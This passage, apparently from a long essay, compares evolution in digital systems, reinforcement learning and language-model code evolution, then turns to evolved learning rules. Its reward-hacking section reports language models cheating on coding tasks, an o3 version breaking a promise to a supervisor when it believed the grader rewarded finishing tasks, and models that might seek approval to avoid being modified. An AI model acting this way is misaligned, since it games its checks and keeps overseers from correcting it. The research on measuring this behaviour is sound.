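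Whether replicators emerged also depended on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself to the neighboring program, replicators took over in nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator that the researchers could write took 60 bytes, and none appeared in the runs. A variant of SUBLEQ that allows a 25-byte replicator also produced none, even after billions of executions.

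Two years later, some of the same researchers revised their explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a direct test for replicators in *BFF*. The test runs a program beside random bytes, then runs the result beside new random bytes, and repeats this for five generations. If enough bytes survive across nine such trials, the program counts as a replicator. This let the researchers record when the first replicator appeared, which earlier work could not separate from when it took over. They compared the soup with a search that generated random programs without any interaction between them.

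| Search method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, byte frequencies taken from the soup shortly before a take-over | 1.7 million |
| Random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |

Knierim and colleagues also tried gradual mutation, because a new random program changes all 64 bytes at once, whereas a typical interaction in the soup changes only 1% or 2% of them. With about one byte in 200 changing per step and a well-chosen mix of new bytes, the search still needed only 1.9 million programs. That result depends on the mix, however. When all values were equally likely, mutating one byte in 100 took about 440 million programs, nearly 90 times as many as the soup. Interaction therefore helps a search that starts with no information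 about which bytes are useful, but a little human knowledge of the language helps more.

A replicator can spread only if programs interact. Programs that mutate separately never copy themselves onto one another, so even a perfect replicator remains a single program. Knierim and colleagues also limited how far copied fragments could combine into longer ones. Replicators still formed under these limits but no longer took over. Chance can therefore produce the first replicator, and selection begins when that replicator makes copies that differ in how well they spread.

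Even a working replicator may fail to spread. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed one in a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs only 22% of the time. Half of the time a replicator is the second program of its pair, and the code in front of it may destroy it before it can run.

### Exploiting a badly written score

Tierra has no stated purpose, so a parasite in it isn't cheating. A designer who imposes a score has a purpose and writes down a measure of it, but selection responds only to the measure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects dozens of stories from researchers in the field about the resulting surprises.

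In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping that they would learn to walk. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, which turned their height into speed. Some added a somersault to get further. To prevent this, Sims had to let the bodies settle before he began measuring.

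In one case, software that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them had to fix a sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

The third took place in Avida. Charles Ofria, one of its developers, wanted to study a population that could not evolve faster reproduction. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system ran the mutant in a separate test environment and killed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates levelled off for a time and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The programs evolved to randomly skip the tasks that sped up their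 reproduction. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still benefit from them afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each lineage in the main environment.

Mutants that happened to behave differently under the test inputs survived, and over many generations their descendants came to look as if they were hiding something, though none of these programs had any concept of a test. The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to find such a loophole in the scoring.

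Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, although it produces no offspring. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes two language models trained on coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both learned to cheat reliably, and GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" beforehand, while Kimi K2.5 did not.

### Models that reason about their grader

GPT-OSS's remark points to a difference from biology. As far as anyone knows, Belyaev's foxes could not work out what the breeder was looking for and act tame to match. A language model has read about how developers train language models, so it may work out during a task what its grader is likely to reward, even if the grader is new to it. It may therefore find a gap between what the grader rewards and what the designers want without needing generations of mutants.

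A model that aims to please the grader is hard to distinguish from one that shares the developers' aims, because both give the same answers when the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on such beliefs.

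Højmark and colleagues train two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature, such as one of two equivalent ways to write a loop in code, while the developers prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then do the same tasks. If they differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the model follows the grader's preferences over the developers', and the size of the difference measures how strongly it does so. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

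This method produced the o3 result, in which later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding evaluations. The versions came from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Comparisons that did not involve the grader, such as users against developers, changed relatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

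A more serious test involved honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents it had read described a grader that rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time if they described a grader that rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Before reading any of the documents, the late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate, so the change in its behavior came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty.

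These were intermediate versions from a single run, and the strength of the trend varied across evaluations. The measure worked well when checked on models with a known bias. Deliberately training GPT-OSS to cheat raised its average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points, but the increase was much smaller in Kimi. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' summary, reports related signs in other companies' models. Anthropic's monitor of internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8.

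A model can also be wrong about what its grader rewards. In OpenAI's example, a model correctly recognizes an alignment test, in which it should refuse a dangerous instruction, but wrongly concludes that the grader rewards obedience. A model may also pursue something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some similar motivations are at least as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

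A model could go further and act to influence how training changes it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek the grader's approval only as a means, for instance to avoid modification and protect another goal. Their definition of reward-seeking does not distinguish such a model from one that seeks approval for its own sake.

The Price equation shows why this would be hard to correct. Selection weakens a trait only if answers that carry the trait score lower than others. If a model has an unwanted goal but gives exactly the answers that a model without the goal would give, the covariance between that goal and reward is zero. Selection then does not weaken the goal, though training might still change it by accident.

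### The first four tests applied

The systems in this section can now be compared on copying, inheritance, unequal numbers of descendants and the standard of success.

| System | Do variants get copied? | Do offspring inherit differences? | Does success change the number of descendants? | What defines success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evolutionary algorithm | Yes, by outside code | Yes | Yes | A designer's score |
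| Tierra | Yes, by their own or a neighbor's code | Yes | Yes | Persistence and copying |
| Avida | Yes, by their own code | Yes | Yes | Copying efficiency and a designer's rewards |
| Soup of random programs | Only after a replicator appears | Only after a replicator appears | Only after a replicator appears | Persistence and copying |
| Reinforcement learning on one language model | No | No, since answers have no parents | No, though rewarded kinds of answer become more probable | A grader's score |

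Tierra and Avida therefore literally involve natural selection, and so does the soup once it contains replicators that vary. Standard evolutionary algorithms meet the same three conditions, though their candidates would never reproduce without the surrounding code. This is only a difference of degree, because Tierra's parasites also rely on copying machinery that belongs to something else, as viruses do. Godfrey-Smith calls such cases scaffolded reproduction.

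Digital systems with literal selection are still far from being alive. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, holds that a living system must build and maintain itself, pursue its own goals and keep adapting in new ways, and finds that no virtual system yet does all of this. Tierra's early burst of parasites and counter-parasites also failed to lead to ever more complex programs.

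Reinforcement learning fails the tests that concern reproduction, yet it exploits badly designed scores just as evolutionary algorithms do. Both apply repeated pressure toward whatever a score rewards, which is enough to produce the problem. The prediction that AI models will learn to game their graders therefore doesn't depend on their training being evolution. Predicting that they will compete to reproduce, as Tierra's programs do, requires evidence that something copies them and that their traits affect how often they are copied.

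## Where new variants come from: random mutation and changes proposed by language models

Selection can only act on variants that exist, so the results of an evolutionary search depend partly on how it produces new ones. Tierra, Avida and most evolutionary algorithms use random mutation. Biologists call such variation blind, because a mutation does not become more likely when it would be useful. Code evolution uses a language model to propose edits. These edits are directed, because the model has learned from human code what tends to work.

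### Why random edits usually break programs

Random mutation worked in Tierra partly because Ray had designed a programming language that tolerates small changes. In an ordinary programming language, one wrong letter in a variable's name will usually stop a program with an error. Genetic programming avoids this by mutating a program's structure instead of its text, for example by swapping one complete expression for another. Most of the resulting programs run, but few do anything useful.

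Many improvements also need several changes at once. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Google DeepMind's system of the same name, which uses language models to evolve programs. One program gained weight decay, a technique that discourages large parameter values. This took one edit to make the training procedure read a setting called "weight_decay" and another, in a distant part of the file, to create that setting. The first edit alone would crash the program, and the second alone would do nothing. If a random mutation had a one-in-a-million chance of producing each edit, it would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing both. Selection would be little help, because neither edit raises the score by itself.

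A language model can write both edits in one attempt because it has learned from human code, where a setting's definition and its use appear together. Programmers can also hand-write mutation operators that preserve such connections, but Novikov and colleagues point out that these operators are hard to design and may miss important features of a problem.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2023. They tested it on the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, without any three lying on a line. Lines may wrap around the edges. In two dimensions the answer is four of the nine points, but the problem quickly becomes very hard as dimensions are added.

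FunSearch's candidates were short programs that gave every point a priority. A fixed procedure then went through the points in order of priority and added each one to a set unless it completed a line. The program's score was the size of that set. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) describes the structure as a genetic algorithm. The population was divided into separate "islands", and programs with higher scores were more likely to appear in the prompt that the language model used to write the next program. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), FunSearch produced the largest improvement in the lower bound for cap sets in 20 years.

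*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes that the language model apparently had no special training on cap sets or even on mathematics. Still, the researchers could not find the same sets with a different language model or with genetic algorithms that used random mutation.

FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of attempts. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of attempts. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. The system then repeats five steps:

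1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions and any background material from the user.
3. A language model proposes changes. Each one consists of an exact passage to find in the parent and a passage to replace it.
4. The system applies the changes and scores the new program, usually on small tests first and on harder ones only if it does well.
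5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

The database is designed to keep different kinds of good programs as well as the best one, so a weaker but unusual program can still have descendants. This matters if the lineage leading to a better program includes a worse one, as it did in Avida.

For many mathematical problems, the evolving program is a search method rather than a solution. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution that earlier programs have found. Early programs in a run tend to be good at making large improvements to a poor solution, and later ones at making fine adjustments.

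AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4 × 4 case. AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement on 49 for complex matrices in 56 years. AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known methods for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes.

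Novikov and colleagues then tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that all touch a central sphere, one more than the previous record.

### What the evolutionary loop adds

These results show that the whole system works, but not how much selection contributed. Novikov and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the system. In one version, the model received the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier results. Other versions left the background material out of the prompt, used only a small language model, or limited the evolving code to one function. The full system did better than every reduced version on both matrix multiplication and the sphere problem.

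However, giving the model the same program every time stops the search from both accumulating changes and favoring better programs. A search could accumulate changes without favoring better programs if it built on earlier programs regardless of their scores.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source code evolution system. According to *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), the system balances strong parent programs against less explored ones, rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones, and learns which of several language models to use.

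Repeated sampling, the simpler of the two baselines, gives a language model the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. The other, sequential sampling, produces programs in generations of 20. From the second generation on, each prompt includes three programs picked at random from those that ran successfully in the previous generation, along with their scores. After ten generations, the search restarts from scratch.

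Gideoni and colleagues took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave each method $20 per problem. All methods used Gemini 2.5 models and prompts with little expert knowledge. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Two of the problems in each count were ties. On average, sequential sampling ranked 1.8, ShinkaEvolve 1.9 and repeated sampling 2.3. Five of the problems show the range of results:

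| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Total radius of 26 circles in a unit square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Smallest triangle formed by 11 points (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
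| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

AlphaEvolve's figures come from its own paper and probably reflect a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

How researchers posed a problem mattered more than which search method they used. The uncertainty inequality concerns how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both stop taking negative values. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting a function built from a few polynomials. Gideoni and colleagues allowed twice as many polynomials and rescaled them to reduce numerical errors. Every method then reached 0.3482, an improvement nearly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. When they instead restricted the circle problem by limiting the circles to a radius of 0.1,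 all three methods got stuck at 2.514.

Expert hints in the prompt had a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for the circle problem includes the best known result and hints such as placing larger circles near the middle. With this prompt, the system found its best packing in all three runs, compared with one of three without the hints. The same hints made both baselines slightly worse, perhaps because the prompt's writers chose them to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

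AlphaEvolve also depended on human preparation. Google DeepMind (2025) said that its researchers could set up most of the experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The comparison has several limits. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because testing all three methods cost more than $70 each time. A second run might have changed some of the close results. Sequential sampling retains a weak form of selection, since programs that crash leave no descendants. The model can also see the scores and may copy more from the better programs. On the sphere problem, every $20 search fell far short of even the old record of 592, so the results are weak evidence of what selection adds in a much larger search.

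The design of the loop can also affect the results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets.

Selection may matter less with a better model. Suppose a program needs five improvements in a row, and each attempt has a probability p of making the next one. A search that keeps every improvement needs about 5/p attempts. A search that starts afresh each time has to make all five in one attempt, which takes about 1/p⁵ attempts. A better model raises p, which reduces the advantage of keeping improvements.

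| Chance of each improvement | Attempts if the search keeps improvements | Attempts if it starts afresh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000,000,000,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 50 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 32 |

Keeping improvements makes the search 200 billion times as fast when most edits are useless, but only about three times as fast when a model's edits succeed half the time. The calculation assumes that each improvement raises the score and that the chances of success are independent, neither of which is quite true in practice. By the same calculation, selection becomes important again when a problem needs many more steps than the model can manage at once.

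Successful lineages in code evolution are short. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems, with 100 rounds per run. The best program in a run was typically six steps from the starting program on mathematical problems and four steps on programming contests. By comparison, the Avida lineage that Lenski and colleagues followed took 111 mutational steps to reach EQU.

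Many of the other rounds achieved little. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. Late progress on mathematical problems often came from adjusting numerical settings. When Pelleriti and colleagues took a program from the middle of a run and tuned these settings with 24 trials of a standard method, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best program in 13 of 15 cases. They also reran the prompts that had produced 36 record-setting programs. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Much of a breakthrough therefore depended on the prompt's contents, which earlier selection had helped to determine.

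Selection can also favor programs that were merely lucky. Gideoni and colleagues tested methods that design "scaffolds", fixed sequences of language-model calls, for answering questions from a mathematics competition. Each scaffold answered 30 questions three times. They estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to half a percentage point would take more than 60 repetitions. With three repetitions, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points, so the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would look about five points better than it is. All the scaffolds the searches selected did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote among repeated answers, so much of the apparent selection was what biologists call drift, or change due to chance.

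### What the language model adds

Researchers can isolate the model's contribution by keeping selection the same and changing only the source of variation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did this in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), testing 15 language models on eight tasks, such as planning short routes and packing items into bins. Every model started from the same population and produced ten new candidates in each of 30 generations, using parents in the top fifth of the population.

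The results differed greatly between models. Models that gave better answers without evolution generally also got better results with it, but this explained only part of the difference. On a route through 60 cities, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small model Mistral 7B did about equally well at first. Gemini then improved steadily, while Mistral kept proposing very different routes and made little progress. The most successful models made frequent small improvements to the candidates they received. Producing more unusual candidates did not by itself lead to better results.

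Frequent improvement predicts a good final score partly by definition, since the final score is the sum of the improvements. Zhang and colleagues found better evidence by having a model that was poor at refining candidates produce some of the offspring in place of a better one. As its share grew, results on the route and packing tasks steadily worsened. The models are old by now, but the experiment suggests that knowing a good answer and improving a given one are separate abilities.

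Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues at IBM compared language-model edits with random mutation more directly in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026). They looked for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. Such a code uses n physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to store k protected ones. Its distance d is the smallest number of qubits on which errors can corrupt the stored information without detection. A good code needs both a high k and a high d, and a common measure of quality is kd²/n.

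The candidates were programs that generate codes of several sizes. In one arm of the comparison, language models edited these programs. In another, a genetic algorithm started from the same kind of program and made random changes to its structure, such as altering a number or duplicating, removing or reordering blocks of code. The researchers then added up the highest k found in each of eight settings:

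| Search | Codes evaluated | Total of the highest k values |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm on programs | 14,000 | 1,037 (average of five runs) |
| One language model | 213,000 | 704 |
| Three language models, small population | 16,000 | 464 |
| Three language models, large population | 50,000 | 704 |
| Random codes | 80,000 | 299 (average of five runs) |

The genetic algorithm scored 47% higher than the best language-model run, using a fraction of the evaluations. But all of its codes had a distance of at most 2, too low to correct a single error. They stored as many qubits as possible, half of n, so their quality was at most ½ × 2² = 2. The language models found codes with distances of 6 and more and a quality of up to 8. One code reached 12, but it was two separate copies of a known code.

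This result leaves open whether random mutation could find good codes. The genetic algorithm was scored only on k, which it maximized. The language models' score also included an estimate of the distance, which was sometimes 12 times too high. Cruz-Benito and colleagues acknowledge both this difference and the unequal budgets. A fair test would use the same scoring function for both searches.

Early in one run, the language model widened the range of numbers to try and added a rule from number theory, which raised the score by 22%. Later, the best code so far happened to keep its two variables separate, and the model added a strategy for generating codes of this type, which raised the score by another 40%. Random changes to existing blocks would be very unlikely to produce such a strategy in one step. But every code of this type had a distance of 2 or 4, so this informed edit mostly exploited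 a flawed score.

The Price equation is one way to separate the effect of selection from the effect of the model. If the trait is a program's score, the selection term is the gain from choosing better parents, and the transmission term is the average change that the edits make. Random mutation makes the transmission term strongly negative, because most mutants are broken. A good model brings it closer to zero or even makes it positive. The parent and child scores that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded would allow this calculation for real runs. It would not fully separate the two effects, because selection determines which programs the model is given and so affects what it proposes next.

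The evidence so far suggests that most of the gains at small budgets come from knowledge, both in the model and in the setup people provide. Selection matters more when each edit is unreliable or when success takes many steps. It is still necessary in the limited sense that something has to test the proposed changes and discard the bad ones.

### Whether directed variation can be Darwinian

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, describes the system's loop as one that "mimics natural selection". Whether the loop actually is natural selection depends partly on whether Darwinian variation has to be blind.

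One view is that the source of variation matters, because Darwin's theory was meant to explain how organisms become well suited to their environments without foresight. The botanist Asa Gray suggested that variation might have been guided in useful directions. Darwin rejected this in 1868 and compared selection to a builder who makes a house from stones that have fallen off a cliff. The shape of each stone has natural causes, but nobody cut the stones for the house. If someone had cut them to fit, that person would deserve most of the credit. On this view, a language model that proposes a clever strategy is like the stonecutter, and calling the process Darwinian hides the model's contribution to the design.

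Godfrey-Smith gives the other answer, that variation need not be random as long as a process meets Lewontin's conditions. AlphaEvolve meets them because its programs differ, inherit most of their parents' code, and have scores that affect how many descendants they leave. Repeated sampling does not meet them, because its programs have no parents, so a method without evolution matched ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems.

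Biologists have faced a similar question about acquired traits. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that animals pass on changes they acquire during life, so that giraffes that stretch for leaves have offspring with longer necks. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested a related idea, that exposing bacteria to a virus causes them to become resistant. They grew many separate cultures and then exposed them to a virus. If exposure caused resistance, every culture should have had a similar number of resistant cells. Instead, most had few or none and a handful had very many, as expected if resistance arises by chance before exposure and an early mutant has time to multiply.

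But not all heritable change in bacteria is blind. Many species copy short pieces of an attacking virus's DNA into their own genome and use them to recognize that virus later. Their descendants inherit these pieces, so an ancestor's encounter with a virus helps protect them from it. Biologists still regard these bacteria as products of natural selection.

AlphaEvolve also has inheritance of this kind. The prompt can include what happened when the parent program ran, so the language model can use that information in its next edit. When the programs are search methods, each new one also starts from the best solution that an earlier program found while running, as if a giraffe inherited its parent's stretched neck.

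Plant breeders direct variation to different degrees. Some treat seeds with radiation and search thousands of random mutants for a useful one. Others cross a high-yielding variety with a disease-resistant one because they expect a good combination, although chance still decides which genes each seed receives. With gene editing, a breeder can change a specific gene whose effect is already known. The more reliably breeders can predict the effect of a change, the fewer variants they need to test. Language-model edits are more like planned crosses than gene edits, because they are much better than random changes but AlphaEvolve still has to test thousands of them.

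The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that any shortcut past blind search contains knowledge that blind variation and selection produced earlier. The human-written code that language models learn from does reflect much trial and error. But people also write code by reasoning, and gradient descent, which put the knowledge into the model, does not involve reproduction. Campbell's argument therefore holds only if selection is defined much more broadly than Lewontin defined it.

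The view based on Lewontin's conditions is more useful here because it separates whether selection occurs from how much it explains. Selection occurs in AlphaEvolve but accounts for a smaller share of its success than in Tierra or Avida. The source of variation is also less able to evolve than in life. The instructions in AlphaEvolve's prompts can evolve alongside the programs, but the language model stays the same throughout a run. A better program does not make the model better at proposing the next one, except indirectly, as when AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used to train later Gemini models.

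## Learning rules that are themselves learned

The search for a better learning rule has a precedent in nature, because evolution produced brains that learn. Learning also affected evolution, although animals do not pass on what they learn through their genes.

### The Baldwin effect

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested in 1896 that learning can guide evolution even if acquired traits are not inherited, an idea now called the Baldwin effect. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) used a deliberately extreme simulation to show how large the effect can be.

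Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of present and absent connections is useful, and all the others are equally useless. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms: 1 makes the connection, 0 leaves it out, and ? installs a switch that the organism can set during its life. The organism learns by setting all its switches at random in each trial and keeping the settings if they complete the useful network.

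The population had 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 trials. At the start, about half of all genes were "?", a quarter were correct and a quarter were wrong. An organism's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to 1 + 19n/1000, where n is the number of trials it had left when it found the useful network. This value is 20 for an organism born with the network, 12.4 for one that finds it on trial 400, and 1 for one that never finds it.

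A single wrong gene makes success impossible, and only about three in 1,000 of the first organisms have none. Among those, the chance of success depends on how many switches are left to guess:

| Correct genes | Switches | Chance of finding the network in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 15 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 62% |
| 15 | 5 | Almost 100% |

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, an organism with 15 correct genes would do no better than one with none if it couldn't learn. Houghton (2024) points out in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning makes a partial set of genes useful when it would otherwise be useless. In Avida, Lenski and colleagues had to reward simpler functions before EQU could evolve, whereas in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation the organisms' own guessing creates the intermediate rewards. Without learning, the simulation never solved the problem, partly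 because mating breaks up a good combination of genes even when one appears.

None of this requires organisms to inherit acquired traits. An organism that finds the right settings for ten switches still passes on ten ? genes, and its offspring have to guess again. The genes improve only because organisms with more correct genes tend to find the network sooner and so leave more offspring. Over generations, correct fixed genes replace most of the switches. The last few tend to remain because selection hardly favors fixing them. An organism with three switches needs only about eight trials and scores about 19.85 out of 20.

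The Baldwin effect works only if the organism can recognize the useful network when it finds it, and that ability has to evolve first. Learning also helps less when the fitness landscape already slopes toward a solution. Hinton and Nowlan concede that biologists who believe natural landscapes are like this have little reason to care about the effect.

### Breeding learning algorithms from nothing

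A computer can search for a learning rule by breeding many candidate rules that mutate and compete. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried this in *AutoML-Zero* with as little human knowledge as they could. Each candidate was a program with three parts. "Setup" prepares a small memory, "Predict" gives an answer for each example, and "Learn" receives the right answer and can change the memory. The researchers gave the programs 65 operations from roughly high-school mathematics, leaving out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

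To score a program, the inner loop runs Setup once and then alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples. It then runs Predict alone on new examples and measures the error. The outer loop starts with a population of empty programs and repeats three steps:

1. It removes the oldest program.
2. It picks a few programs at random, usually ten, and copies the best of them.
3. It usually mutates the copy by adding or removing an instruction, changing part of one, or replacing all the instructions in one of the three parts.

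Even the best program is eventually the oldest, so it can last only through its descendants.

Good programs are rare in this space. For linear regression, a very simple learning problem, only about one random program in ten million matched a hand-designed solution. Evolution found such programs five times as often as random search did, and its advantage grew on harder problems.

In one experiment, programs evolved to imitate "teacher" neural networks. When they were scored on a single teacher, the evolved program had that teacher's parameters written directly into it. When they were scored on 100 different teachers, no fixed set of parameters could match them all, and evolution produced a two-layer network with backpropagation code to train it. This fits a standard argument in biology that natural selection favors learning when the environment is unpredictable, while in a constant environment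 genes can encode the right behavior directly.

Real and colleagues then evolved programs to tell apart pairs of categories in small photographs. The best program reached 84.1% accuracy on test images, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear method. The evolved program added noise to its inputs, rescaled its gradients and combined parameters from different stages of training. Researchers already knew versions of all three techniques, and the programs could not express convolutions, an operation central to the best image models of the time. The result showed that evolution could rediscover good ideas, but it did not advance the state of the art.

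### Lion

Later work kept the evolutionary search but mostly stopped starting from empty programs. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched only for a better optimizer, the part of training that turns gradients into changes of the parameters. They filled the first population with copies of AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. The system recognized duplicates without running them, so it tested only 20,000 to 30,000. The whole effort used many Google TPU chips, and a single chip would have needed about 3,000 days to do the same computation. By comparison, a random search of two million programs found nothing as good as AdamW.

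By the end of a search, about 70% of the statements in a typical program had no effect on its output. The researchers allowed such statements because a later mutation could make them useful. Many of the steps that led to EQU in Avida were neutral too.

The search tested programs on small tasks that took at most 20 minutes, but real training runs can be over 10,000 times as large. Many programs kept improving on the small tasks while becoming worse on larger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times as large and kept those that still beat the baseline. They then simplified the chosen program, partly by hand, removing several functions that made no difference to the results, and called the optimizer Lion, short for "evolved sign momentum".

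Let g be the current gradient for a parameter θ, and let m be the momentum, a running average of past gradients. Lion makes three calculations at each step:

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

θ ← θ − η(sign(c) + λθ)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of weight decay, and β₁ and β₂ are normally 0.9 and 0.99. The sign function returns +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Suppose m is −0.02 and g is 0.5. Then c is −0.018 + 0.05 = 0.032, so its sign is +1. With a step size of 0.0001 and no weight decay, θ falls by 0.0001, and it would fall by the same amount if g were 50.

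Lion needs less memory than Adam because it stores one running average for each parameter instead of two. On some image tasks, Lion reached the same accuracy as AdamW with a fifth of the pre-training compute. The gains were smaller elsewhere. In the largest language-model experiment, which used models of up to 7.5 billion parameters, the models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, but they did slightly better on later tests. Google also used Lion to train a production model that predicts clicks on search ads.

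*Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) reports that Lion matches or outperforms Adam on several large tasks, but *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) warns that the sign function's abrupt jump from −1 to +1 can prevent some models from converging, and describes a variant with a smoother function. A separate evolutionary search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also arrived at sign-based updates, but kept some of Adam's adaptive scaling. That search scored candidates on training runs of only 500 steps, so it provides limited support for using Lion's approach in long runs.

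### Improving one rule with a meta-gradient

An outer loop can also improve a single rule by calculating how a change to it would affect the learner. For example, in the one-parameter model from the discussion of force and metric, performance is −(θ − 3)², and θ starts at 1, where the slope is 4. If the learning rule is "multiply the slope by α and move that far", one step takes θ to 1 + 4α, which is 1.4 when α = 0.1.

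The outer loop calculates how a change in α affects performance after the update. Increasing α by a tiny amount moves the new θ by 4 times that amount. At θ = 1.4 the slope of performance is 3.2, so the meta-gradient is 4 × 3.2 = 12.8. Because this is positive, the outer loop increases α. If it keeps doing this in small enough steps, α settles at 0.5, which takes θ to the optimum in one move. Newton's method got the same value from the curvature, while the outer loop found it from the learner's performance.

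For a rule with parameters η and a learner with parameters θ, the general form is

∇η J = (∇η θ)(∇θ J)

The first factor describes how the rule affects the trained learner's parameters, and the second describes how those parameters affect the learner's performance J. The first factor has to account for every update the learner makes, so computing it over thousands of updates takes a great deal of memory. Researchers usually stop the calculation after a limited number of updates, which can bias it against rules whose benefits take longer to appear.

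*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) used meta-gradients on simple tasks, such as grid worlds, to find a learning rule called Learned Policy Gradient. New agents could then use the rule to learn Atari video games.

### DiscoRL

Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*, applied the approach at a much larger scale. Its learning rule is itself a neural network, called the meta-network. It starts with random parameters, so at first it is a random rule. The discovery process works as follows:

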